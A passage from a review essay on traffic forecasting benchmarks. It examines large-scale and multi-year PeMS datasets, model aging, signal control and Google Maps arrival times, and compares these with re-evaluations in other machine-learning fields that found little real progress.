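$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+N-1}$$

which is 42 percent with the 207 sensors of METR-LA but 1.7 percent with 8,600 sensors. Training can compensate by raising the useful scores, but each sensor still has only two embeddings of ten numbers with which to single out its neighbours.

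This may help explain why Graph WaveNet's lead over DCRNN shrinks from 13 percent in San Diego to 3 percent across California. A newer model's lead over Graph WaveNet could also look larger across the state than in one county, because Graph WaveNet performs poorly with so many sensors.

### Models built for thousands of sensors

*Efficient Large-Scale Traffic Forecasting with Transformers* (2024) presents PatchSTG, a model that reduces the computation needed for attention by grouping sensors into patches by location. It alternates between attention among sensors in the same patch and attention among sensors in the same position in different patches. With 512 patches of 24 places, each sensor attends to about 536 places per pair of layers instead of all 8,600 sensors. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy on four large datasets, with up to ten times faster training and up to four times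 better use of memory.

In *SqLinear*, Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that these patches have 12,288 places for 8,600 sensors, which increases computation by 43 percent. Their model splits the map into fuller, more compact patches and replaces attention with linear layers. Like STID, it gives each sensor a trainable label. They report a 2.30 percent lower MAE on average across four large datasets, and 13 to 31 percent shorter training times in tests with more sensors or longer horizons. The accuracy gain is similar to those that papers report on the small datasets.

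### Every street in two cities

Highway sensors are often far apart, and most have only two direct neighbours on the road. City streets should give a graph model more connections to learn from. Velikonivtsev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Forecasting on Metropolis-Scale Road Networks*, released data for two cities, with 53,530 and 94,009 road segments. They estimated speeds and volumes from vehicles' GPS signals between July and the end of October 2024. Two segments are linked if they meet and traffic rules allow driving from one to the other.

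The researchers looked for existing models in two public code libraries but could train only four of them on the smaller city with an 80 GB graphics card. One of these, STGCN, ran out of memory on the larger city. The table shows MAEs for three of the four models, along with two simple rules, a linear model and the researchers' own graph model. Scores for the trained models are means of three runs.

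| Method | Larger city, volume | Larger city, speed | Smaller city, volume | Smaller city, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time last week | 2.540 | 5.700 | 0.926 | 5.476 |
| Latest reading | 2.641 | 4.576 | 0.957 | 4.240 |
| Linear model | 2.284 | 4.229 | 0.806 | 3.951 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.368 | 4.516 | 0.792 | 4.204 |
| DCRNN | 2.212 | 3.988 | 0.765 | 3.704 |
| STGCN | out of memory | out of memory | 0.777 | 3.663 |
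| New graph model with attention | 2.050 | 3.724 | 0.733 | 3.353 |

DCRNN's error is 3 to 6 percent below the linear model's. Graph WaveNet's error is 4 to 7 percent above the linear model's in three of the four tests. These Graph WaveNet results, from the table by Velikonivtsev and colleagues, don't support their statement that the spatial-temporal models perform better than all methods without a graph.

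The training settings may be to blame, because all models had the same learning rate and only five passes through the data, or about 4,400 updates. On METR-LA, the same number of updates would be about 12 passes with a batch size of 64.

The new graph model is much simpler. A single linear layer turns each segment's past hour of data into a list of numbers, and graph layers then pass information between connected segments. The graph model's error is 9 to 15 percent lower than the linear model's, which is good evidence that neural networks can improve forecasts on city streets.

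The gain reported by Velikonivtsev and colleagues is weaker evidence that the graph helps. They took their design from time-series models and replaced the ordinary feed-forward layers with graph layers, but they did not report results for a version with the original layers. Since they also used a trainable embedding for each segment, that version would have been similar to STID and would have shown how much of the gain came from the road connections.

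### Sensors added over the years

Road authorities also add and remove detectors. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compiles yearly sensor lists and traffic flows for nine PeMS districts, with some records going back 25 years or more. District 5 grew from 6 sensors in 2005 to 572 in 2025. District 4, which the paper calls PEMS04, had 4,110 sensors in 2025, whereas the standard dataset of that name has 307.

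For each year, the researchers used the first 31 days of data and tested the models on the last six of those days. The 24 years tested in District 4 give about 149 test days, but nearly all are in January. The researchers compared 13 methods in Districts 4 and 5. These are the MAEs, averaged over the years, for seven of those methods and a simple rule.

| Method | District 4 | District 5 |
|---|---|---|
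| Latest reading | 27.75 | 15.27 |
| Simple graph model, trained in the first year only | 42.10 | 27.44 |
| Same model, retrained from scratch every year | 22.08 | 11.92 |
| Same model, fine-tuned every year | 21.39 | 11.52 |
| DCRNN, retrained every year | 24.46 | 12.48 |
| ASTGCN, retrained every year | 23.01 | 11.77 |
| PECPM, with a memory of traffic patterns | 20.76 | 13.47 |
| EAC, with small updates for each sensor | 24.51 | 14.06 |

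A model that is never updated does worse than repeating the latest reading. Among the updated models, the ranking depends on the district. PECPM, a method designed for growing networks, is the most accurate in District 4 but eighth of 13 in District 5. The researchers ran seven of the methods in all nine districts, and the simple graph model, fine-tuned each year on that year's data, had the lowest error in eight. The specialised methods among the seven therefore had no consistent advantage over it.

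Some of the scores probably reflect poor settings rather than poor designs. T-GCN had an error of 130.50 in District 4, close to the 134.81 from always forecasting the training mean, so its training evidently failed. DCRNN's error was 11 percent above that of the simple model retrained from scratch, but other reruns have shown that DCRNN is sensitive to its training schedule.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues also bears on the value of the graph. They trained models for 2018 to 2025 either on all sensors or only on those present in every year, then tested both versions on the long-standing sensors. In District 5, 58 percent of the 2025 sensors were outside that group, yet including them changed the average error on the long-standing sensors by less than 1 percent. In District 6, the error rose slightly, also by less than 1 percent. At least for this simple model, adding neighbouring sensors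 did little to improve forecasts for the existing ones.

### How quickly trained models age

On the standard datasets, the test period follows the training data within a few weeks. *EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive to compare models trained five years before the target year with new models of the same design trained in that year. For both, a small linear correction for each sensor adjusted the forecasts as true readings arrived. The table shows how much higher the old models' errors were across 16 combinations of district and year.

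| Model | Extra error after five years | Extra error after refreshing the sensor labels |
|---|---|---|
| STAEformer | 18.0% | 3.3% |
| Graph WaveNet | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| STID | 4.5% | 1.5% |

STAEformer relies most heavily on labels and also loses accuracy fastest over time. In a related test on 12 combinations, old STAEformer models had 48 percent higher errors than new ones when neither received the running correction. With the correction, retraining only the labels on about a week of recent data cut the extra error from 17.7 to 2.5 percent. Retraining only the weights that all sensors share left it at 7.8 percent.

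A label learned from old data describes what was typical of its sensor at the time, so it becomes less accurate as commuting patterns change. Part of the accuracy that labels add on the standard datasets is therefore temporary, although a road authority can restore most of it with little effort.

### New models and pre-trained models on the same archive

The EvoST paper also compares models trained separately for each year, which gives a better idea of how well the newer designs carry over. The third network, in New South Wales, Australia, has hourly data. "Fine-tuned" models were trained further on each year's traffic.

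| Model | District 3 | District 4 | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 15.73 | 23.58 | 182.20 |
| DCRNN | 14.99 | 22.22 | 179.87 |
| Graph WaveNet | 15.33 | 23.41 | 170.89 |
| STID | 15.14 | 22.43 | 153.63 |
| STAEformer | 12.26 | 19.38 | 96.12 |
| Chronos-2, not fine-tuned | 15.27 | 21.58 | 227.74 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 13.31 | 18.94 | 160.20 |
| TimesFM-2.5, fine-tuned | 14.16 | 20.92 | 215.22 |
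| Moirai-2.0, fine-tuned | 13.95 | 20.68 | 142.36 |
| EvoST | 10.92 | 16.58 | 65.16 |

STAEformer's error is 18 percent below DCRNN's in District 3, 13 percent in District 4 and 47 percent in New South Wales. These gains are larger than most reruns found on the standard datasets, and cover many years of data. They are some of the strongest evidence that newer designs have brought real progress.

However, the gap between DCRNN and DLinear, which has no calendar inputs, is suspiciously small. On the standard PEMS04 dataset, DLinear's published error was 44 percent above DCRNN's rerun error, but here it is only 5 to 6 percent above DCRNN's in the two Californian districts. DCRNN may have been undertrained, since each year provides only about 19 days of training data.

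The averaging also plays a role. Yin and colleagues calculated the mean error up to each of the twelve steps and then averaged those twelve means. Step j therefore has the weight

$$w_j=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=j}^{12}\frac{1}{h}$$

The first five minutes count for 26 percent of the result and the last five for 0.7 percent. This weighting favours methods that do well at short horizons.

Chronos-2 is a strong baseline in California. Without fine-tuning, it has a lower error in District 4 than DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and STID, which were trained on the district's own data. With fine-tuning, it is 2 percent more accurate than STAEformer in District 4 but 9 percent less accurate in District 3. On the hourly Australian data, it is much less accurate than STAEformer.

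EvoST has the lowest error in all three columns, but it has an advantage over the other models. It starts from a trained STAEformer and keeps correcting its forecasts with true readings that arrive during the test. A real forecasting system could do the same, including one based on Chronos-2. Across ten networks, this correction alone lowered the error by 8.7 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for the full method. EvoST also normalised its inputs differently from the baselines, which seems to explain about another 4 percent in District 3.

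### Do better forecasts improve traffic signals?

A real reduction in error is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, using a simulation of nine signalised junctions in Xuancheng, China. They reconstructed demand from 29 days of traffic records and kept the last seven days for testing. A model based on decision trees predicted, for each of the next 15 minutes, how many vehicles would enter the network and where they would go next. Its MAE for individual movements was 3.9 percent lower than that of a historical average.

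The controllers chose which movements would get a green light. The simplest followed a fixed schedule. MaxPressure favoured movements with long queues behind the signal and free space beyond it. The other three simulated the next 60 seconds for every feasible combination of signals and chose the one with the lowest penalty for queues and nearly full roads. One assumed no new arrivals, one used the forecasts, and one was given vehicles' exact departure times.

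The table shows the results for 7 to 8 a.m., averaged over the seven test days. A queue of ten vehicles for one minute counts as 600 vehicle-seconds.

| Controller | Queue, in vehicle-seconds | Compared with no new arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 1,069,814 | +25.7% |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | +0.1% |
| Simulation, no new arrivals | 851,022 | – |
| Simulation with forecasts | 902,821 | +6.1% |
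| Simulation with exact future departures | 879,866 | +3.4% |

Using current queues instead of a fixed schedule reduced queueing by a fifth. Adding forecasts increased queueing by 6 percent, or about 14 more waiting vehicles on average. With only seven test days, the 95 percent interval ranges from a 13 percent increase to a 1 percent reduction, so the study shows no reliable benefit from forecasts but doesn't establish that they made control worse.

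The controller with exact future departures also failed to reduce queues, so more accurate forecasts were unlikely to help this controller. One reason is that only two of the nine junctions offered a real choice between signal settings. The controller's internal simulation also differed from the test environment when two movements competed for the same green time. Its cost function penalised nearly full roads as well as queues. Exact departures did reduce the time that roads were nearly full by 4 percent, though this result is also uncertain.

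Information about future traffic can help when the controller is able to act on it. In an artificial example with a known burst on one approach, it reduced the controller's internal cost by 61.5 percent.

The study provides little evidence about graph models, since its forecaster was not one. The improvement was also small in absolute terms, with the average error for a movement falling from 0.84 to 0.81 vehicles a minute, a difference of about one vehicle every half hour. A larger reduction in error, or a network with more junctions that can respond, might give a different result.

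### Arrival times in Google Maps

Field results from navigation are more encouraging. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion et al., 2021) describes a graph network that Google had deployed to estimate arrival times. The network produced fewer estimates with errors above a set threshold than the previous production system did, with a reduction of more than 40 percent in cities such as Sydney.

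This is strong evidence that a graph network can be useful in practice. But the comparison is with Google's previous system, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the graph. It also doesn't show whether the models published since 2018 have become more useful, because estimating how long a trip will take is a different task from forecasting readings at fixed sensors.

### Average error and congestion

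Drivers and road authorities need accurate forecasts most when roads are congested, but most readings in a speed dataset come from free-flowing traffic. If a share c of readings comes from congested periods, the overall error is

$$\mathrm{MAE}=(1-c)\,\mathrm{MAE}_{\mathrm{free}}+c\,\mathrm{MAE}_{\mathrm{congested}}$$

Suppose 10 percent of readings are congested, and a model's mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.5 miles per hour in free-flowing traffic and 12 in congestion. Its overall MAE is 2.55. A new model with errors of 1.2 and 13 has an overall MAE of 2.38, which is 7 percent lower, but its error in congestion is 8 percent higher.

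The same speed error also matters more on a slow road. A 5-mile trip takes 5 minutes at 60 miles per hour, and a forecast of 55 would overestimate it by 27 seconds. At 15 miles per hour, the trip takes 20 minutes, and a forecast of 10 would overestimate it by 10 minutes. Both forecasts are off by 5 miles per hour, so MAE and RMSE would treat them the same.

Flow data make congestion harder to identify. A low count can mean an empty road at night or a queue that barely moves, so errors grouped by flow don't separate the two. The city datasets contain both speed and volume, which would make the two cases easier to tell apart.

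There is some evidence on unusual traffic, which overlaps with congestion but excludes ordinary, predictable rush-hour jams. Lee and colleagues grouped forecasts on the four standard flow datasets by how far traffic departed from the previous week's pattern. Models with similar errors in normal traffic could have different errors in unusual traffic. On PEMS04, the errors of DSTAGNN and LHMformer rose steeply as traffic became more irregular, while SIMBAD's rose less.

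In the Xuancheng study, the forecasts' advantage over the historical average was 8.2 percent during periods of high demand, about twice the overall figure. However, their uncertainty estimates were less reliable in those periods. Intervals meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contained 91 percent overall but only 76 percent during high demand.

Part of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the cases. They identified periods of high demand only after the demand had occurred, which selects many moments when traffic exceeded expectations. Long and colleagues therefore recommend grouping errors by conditions a controller can observe when making a decision, such as the current queue or the predicted load.

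## What re-evaluations in other fields found

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have also rerun old and new methods under the same conditions, and most found much less progress than the original papers reported. These studies help explain how a field can publish improvements for years without improving much, and some of the same causes appear in traffic forecasting. They don't show how common the problem is, because researchers tend to re-evaluate a field when they already suspect that something is wrong.

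### Search engines, 1998 to 2008

Search engine researchers test their systems on shared collections of documents and queries, many of them from a series of evaluations called TREC. A common score is mean average precision (MAP). For each relevant document, it takes the share of results that are relevant from the top of the ranking down to that document, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the system scores (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75 on that query.

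Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected the scores that papers at two major conferences had reported between 1998 and 2008. The papers reported improvements in dozens of experiments, often statistically significant ones, but Armstrong and colleagues found little sign that the basic task of ranking documents for a query had improved. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, reports that the survey covered 108 papers and that many results from 2008 were below the median of the systems entered in TREC a decade earlier.

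Weak baselines made this possible. Raising MAP from 0.18 to 0.20 would be an 11 percent gain and could easily be statistically significant, but Terrier, a free search system, scored 0.248 on one of the main collections. Only four results published for that collection since Terrier's release in 2005 were higher.

Later researchers could also study the answers, which the original TREC entrants did not have. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues found only three papers with scores above the best original automatic entry for this kind of task.

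Lin (2018) repeated the criticism and pointed to computational linguistics as a better example. Papers there reproduce the existing table of results and add a row for the new method, which makes it harder to leave out a strong competitor. Traffic forecasting papers often do the same, but once a badly trained baseline is in the table, later papers copy its score too.

### Recommender systems, 2015 to 2018

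Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined neural networks that recommend a short list of items to each user. They found 18 relevant papers at four conferences but could reproduce only seven with the original code and data. They compared these seven networks with simple methods, mostly rules that recommend items similar to a user's past choices or items that similar users chose, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh network clearly beat the simple methods but did not always beat a well-tuned linear model.

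One setting shows why tuning matters even for simple rules. The similarity of items i and j is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{r_i\cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert+h}$$

where r_i is a list of ones and zeros that records which users chose item i, and h is a constant. If a single user chose both items and nobody else chose either, their similarity is 1 when h is zero, the same as for two items that share 100 users. With h = 10, the similarity is 0.09 for the pair with one user and 0.91 for the pair with 100.

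The paper on CMN, one of the seven networks, compared it with a rule of this kind that lacked the constant h. The paper didn't explain how its baselines were tuned. In the rerun, CMN lost its lead. The table shows the percentage of five-item recommendation lists that included an item the researchers had hidden from the model.

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |
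| Similar users | 82.1 | 68.9 | 35.1 |
| Similar items | 81.2 | 69.7 | 38.2 |
| Simple graph method | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| CMN | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

CMN trails by at most 2 percent on the first two datasets, which is close to a tie. On Epinions, it beats the similarity rules but does much worse than recommending the same list to everyone, a baseline the original paper left out. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

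### Metric learning, 2006 to 2019

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with a photo of one bird finds others of the same species. Papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of methods from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 methods that differ mainly in the loss they minimise. Each method used the same network and image processing, and was given 50 rounds of automatic tuning and ten final runs. The table shows the percentage of images whose closest neighbour belonged to the same class.

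| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend as relatively flat. On the birds, the contrastive loss from 2006 is still the most accurate.

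Metric learning's trend on the cars dataset looks flatter when measured by accuracy than by error. Accuracy rises by only 5 percent, from 81.8 to 85.5, but the share of misses falls by a fifth, from 18.2 to 14.5. Traffic papers report errors, so their percentages are more comparable to the fall in misses. Across the six standard traffic datasets, D2STGNN's rerun error was about 6 percent below DCRNN's on average, so the "flat" trend on the cars dataset may represent a larger improvement than the one from DCRNN to D2STGNN.

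The old losses had looked so poor largely because of how a 2016 paper implemented them. From a batch of N images, it used only N/2 pairs for the contrastive loss. With 32 images, that is 16 of 496 possible pairs. It also chose a poor setting for the triplet loss, which compares an image's distance to a matching image, d_p, with its distance to a different one, d_n:

$$L=\max(0,\;d_p-d_n+m)$$

The paper set the margin m to 1, while the best value is usually around 0.1. If an image is 0.6 from a matching image and 0.9 from a non-matching one, the loss is zero with a margin of 0.1 but 0.7 with a margin of 1, so the network keeps adjusting images that it already places correctly. Most later papers quoted the low scores instead of retraining networks with the old losses.

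Most papers also used no validation set. Researchers measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value, so a high score could reflect chance variation as well as a good method.

### A linear model against Transformers

Long-term time series forecasting is the field most similar to traffic forecasting. Its models predict up to 720 steps ahead, compared with twelve in traffic forecasting. One of its standard datasets, Traffic, contains hourly road occupancy from 862 sensors in the San Francisco area. Researchers normalise the data and usually report the mean squared error (MSE).

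Between 2019 and 2022, a series of Transformers reported large gains on this task. In a paper published at a conference in 2023, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with a single linear layer:

$$\hat X_i = W X_i$$

Here X_i holds the past readings of series i, and W is a matrix of weights that all series share. With 336 readings as input and 96 forecasts, W has 32,256 weights. The model doesn't use calendar information or readings from other series. One variant, DLinear, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies a separate linear layer to each. DLinear later became a common baseline in traffic papers too.

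The linear models usually had a 20 to 50 percent lower MSE than FEDformer, the best of the Transformers. On the Traffic dataset, the linear model's MSE for forecasts 96 hours ahead was 0.410, 30 percent lower than FEDformer's 0.587. The gap in MAE, which does not square the errors, was smaller, at 23 percent. On one dataset of electrical transformer temperatures, the two models were almost equal at this horizon. On exchange rates, repeating the last value gave an MSE 45 percent lower than FEDformer's.

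Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the Transformers' earlier success to an unequal comparison. The older baselines forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in, so their errors accumulated over hundreds of steps, while the Transformers produced all steps at once. DCRNN also forecasts step by step and Graph WaveNet produces all steps at once, but the difference seems to matter less over twelve steps, since the two models tied on both speed datasets in the BasicTS+ rerun.

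### The Transformer designers' reply

Research on Transformers continued after the linear result. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) argues that, given their success with language, researchers hadn't yet used them well for time series. It describes newer designs, including PatchTST, which treats a stretch of consecutive readings as one unit, and iTransformer, which applies attention between series instead of between time steps.

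PatchTST's improvement over the linear model DLinear held up in a rerun. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same inputs and tuned both in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper presented at a conference in 2026. At 96 steps ahead, PatchTST's MSE was 11 to 20 percent lower than DLinear's on all four datasets, including 15 percent lower on Traffic. The linear model did beat the Transformers of 2022, but that result does not extend to all Transformers.

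### Five models and no clear winner

In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks as they searched for good settings. They concluded that small changes to the experiment can overturn the belief that new models keep improving on old ones.

An earlier version, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), gives detailed results for five models. The table shows how often each model won in its own paper and its average rank in the rerun, both based on MSE. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3.

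| Model | Year | Share of wins in its own paper | Average rank in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 2022 | 50.0% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 2023 | 87.5% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 2024 | 93.8% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 2024 | 33.3% | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 2024 | 85.7% | 2.93 |

The iTransformer paper raised the model's share of wins from 33.3 to 71.4 percent by averaging over horizons and over four similar datasets. In the rerun, iTransformer's large lead came from one dataset of brain recordings. Its average MSE was 0.57, against 0.71 for TimeXer, but without that dataset the averages were 0.48 and 0.49. On a subset of six datasets, leaving out one forecast horizon at a time produced three different winners.

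Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model, iPatch, which had the best average rank. A test of all six models' ranks gave a p-value of 0.95, so the differences were no larger than chance would usually produce. But a test of ranks on 14 datasets can miss real differences, especially when models have different strengths. PatchTST's MSE was 8 percent lower than DLinear's on weather data and 3 percent higher on one set of electrical transformer temperatures.

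The evidence from Brigato and colleagues that iPatch improves even on iTransformer is also weak. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still win on at least 11 datasets in about 6 percent of such comparisons. Brigato and colleagues compared 15 pairs of models, which makes it more likely that at least one pair would show such a gap by chance.

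Model rankings also depend on how many datasets are used. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 models on 13 datasets, then on smaller selections of them. Selectively choosing four datasets could make 46 percent of the models appear to be the best and 77 percent appear to be in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of identifying the wrong model as best by about 40 percent. Most traffic papers use between two and six datasets, all from one state, so good results on them are limited evidence of how well a model would forecast traffic elsewhere.

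### Inputs and settings that outweigh the design

Moretti and colleagues changed individual inputs and components to see how much each one mattered. The next table shows some of their results for forecasts 96 hours ahead on the Traffic dataset.

| Change | Model | MSE before | MSE after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar inputs added | PatchTST | 0.383 | 0.355 | −7% |
| Calendar inputs added | iTransformer | 0.444 | 0.409 | −8% |
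| Separate parameters for each sensor added | iTransformer | 0.409 | 0.435 | +6% |
| Attention between sensors removed | iTransformer | 0.393 | 0.390 | −1% |
| 336 hours of input instead of 96, with tuning | DLinear | 0.609 | 0.407 | −33% |

Giving all models the same settings can favour one of them, as the last row shows. PatchTST's MSE is 42 percent below DLinear's with 96 hours of input, but only 15 percent below with 336 hours. Brigato and colleagues note that an influential benchmark gave all models 96 steps of input for fairness, although Zeng and colleagues had warned that their linear model needs a longer input. A shared training schedule may have had a similar effect in comparisons with DCRNN.

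Removing attention between series barely changed the error on three of the four datasets and lowered it by 7 percent on the fourth, solar power. This weakens the case for linking sensors when forecasting days ahead, but it has little bearing on a 15-minute traffic forecast.

The results for separate sensor parameters also differ from those in short-term traffic forecasting. Adding these parameters made iTransformer and a plain Transformer worse on the Traffic dataset, while in short-term forecasting, sensor labels were among the most useful parts of STID and STAEformer. On electricity and weather data, separate parameters lowered the error of all four models tested by 3 to 16 percent.

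*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that simple methods do well on the standard datasets because the data repeat so regularly. On hourly data from one electricity transformer, a classical autoregression had an average MSE of 0.395 over four horizons, 22 percent lower than PatchTST's 0.507.

However, Saqur and colleagues took the PatchTST score from another paper. When Brigato and colleagues tuned PatchTST for the same data, its MSE was 0.414, which would reduce the autoregression's lead to 5 percent. HA+LR also benefited from comparison with copied neural network scores, so studies that criticize deep learning need well-tuned neural networks too.

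Gains can also slow because models are close to the best accuracy that any model could reach. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) found that gains on four standard benchmarks had slowed sharply over three years, and called for an estimate of that limit. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a field has nearly solved its benchmarks or run out of ideas. Either could explain why published METR-LA errors cluster between 3.34 and 3.41.

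*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that average error on fixed benchmarks can become the goal of research instead of a way to judge forecasts. Traffic papers run the same risk when they report only an average error dominated by free-flowing roads.

### Old and new graph networks

Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, re-evaluated Transformers in graph learning, the wider field behind many traffic models. They compared three older graph networks with graph Transformers on a standard task, classifying the points of a network, for example by assigning a topic to each article in a citation network. With slight tuning, the older models matched or beat recent Transformers on 17 of 18 datasets, although earlier papers had often reported much higher accuracy for Transformers.

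This resembles Graph WaveNet's recovery after better training. The old networks that did so well pass information along the links between neighbouring points, so the result isn't evidence against using graphs.

In *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers concentrate on narrow areas such as two-dimensional molecular graphs and neglect uses such as chip design and databases. They also argue that many benchmark graphs represent the underlying data poorly. The traffic flow datasets may have a similar weakness, since their road graphs contain only about one link per sensor.

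### Counting past crashes

Patel (2026), in *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, the most recent case, studied graph networks that predict where crashes will happen. Patel rebuilt the data for three London boroughs from public sources and tested a network published in 2024, a new network and a rule that ranks road segments by their number of past crashes. The score is the percentage of a day's crashes that fall on the 20% of segments with the highest predicted risk, so a random ranking scores about 20.

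| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Past crashes, about eight years | 83.9 |
| Past crashes, last five years | 81.0 |
| Patel's graph network | 80.1 |
| Published graph network | 66.6 |

The paper that introduced the published network reported a score of 72.6 for the network and 45.0 for a historical average, which was limited to the dataset's single year of history. When Patel varied how much history the crash count used, its score ranged from 22.7 to 83.9, and with one year it scored about the same as the published average. Much of the network's apparent lead may therefore come from giving the baseline too little history. DLinear and the simplest ARIMA models are at a similar disadvantage in traffic papers because they lack the weekly pattern.

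Patel's new data had a larger share of days without crashes than the original (99.97 percent against about 96), for unclear reasons. The task may therefore have been harder than the one the published network was designed for. History also mattered less in a much larger dataset from Delaware, where extending it from one month to ten years raised the score by only 5 points, although the gain was 18 points when the task was to pick out the riskiest 5 percent of segments.

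The study also shows that ablation results can be unreliable. Patel found eleven design choices that appeared to have a significant effect in one borough. Only four of those effects held up on further testing, and four of the other seven reversed direction. One way of scaling the inputs raised the score by 5.8 points in one borough and lowered it by 39.7 in another. Many traffic papers test their components on one or two datasets with a single run per variant, so their ablation results may not hold up either.

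### Fields and tasks that did improve

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to the stagnation in their survey. Scores on a 2003 TREC task, which asked systems to find the key web pages on a topic, kept rising in later papers. One task therefore progressed while another stagnated under the same conferences and reviewing habits.

Moretti and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks have driven great progress elsewhere, citing ImageNet in image recognition, CASP in protein structure prediction and the M competitions in forecasting. The M competitions helped to show, for example, that one model trained on many series can beat a separate model for each.

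Entrants in CASP and the M competitions must submit their predictions before they see the answers, a safeguard that the standard traffic datasets lack. Each team also tunes its own method, so comparisons don't rely on versions that rivals tuned with less care. Traffic researchers could adopt this arrangement fairly easily, because PeMS records new traffic every day.

### Which causes apply to traffic forecasting

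The evidence for traffic is strong for some of these causes and indirect for others.

| Cause | Clear example elsewhere | Evidence in traffic forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Old models tuned less than new ones | older graph networks | shown: better training brought Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS04 below every published score |
| Copied scores | metric learning | shown: five papers list identical scores for DCRNN and Graph WaveNet |
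| Simple baselines with too little information | crash prediction | shown: HA+LR has a far lower error than the usual statistical baselines |
| Credit given to the wrong component | attention between series | partly shown: sensor labels and the day of the week explain some gains |
| Favourable choice of datasets | long-term forecasting | partly shown: STID's early results left out two datasets on which it loses to Graph WaveNet |
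| Failed models left unpublished | hard to observe in any field | inferred |
| Repeated use of one test set | metric learning | inferred |

Unequal tuning and copied scores had the largest measured effect, since together they account for most of the apparent gain from DCRNN to D2STGNN on PEMS04. Researchers may choose favourable datasets without meaning to, and STID's omissions may have had an ordinary reason such as lack of time.

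Nobody can count the failed models that researchers never published, but there is an indirect sign of them. Nearly every new traffic model beats its baselines in its own paper, yet in one rerun on PEMS04, half of the newer models had a higher error than Graph WaveNet. Poor training in the rerun could also produce this pattern.

Reusing a test set is a subtler problem in traffic forecasting than it was in metric learning, because traffic researchers normally have a validation set. But they still see the test score of each version they try, and they read papers whose designs did well on the same weeks of traffic. Over many papers, this could favour models that happen to suit those weeks. No study seems to have measured the effect by testing the standard models on later weeks from the same sensors.

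The nearest substitute is the yearly PeMS archive, which mostly covers periods that the models' designers didn't use. STAEformer kept a clear lead over DCRNN on that data. The lead should have shrunk there if it came mainly from fitting the usual test weeks. Even if DCRNN was somewhat undertrained in that comparison, test-set reuse probably doesn't explain all of STAEformer's improvement.
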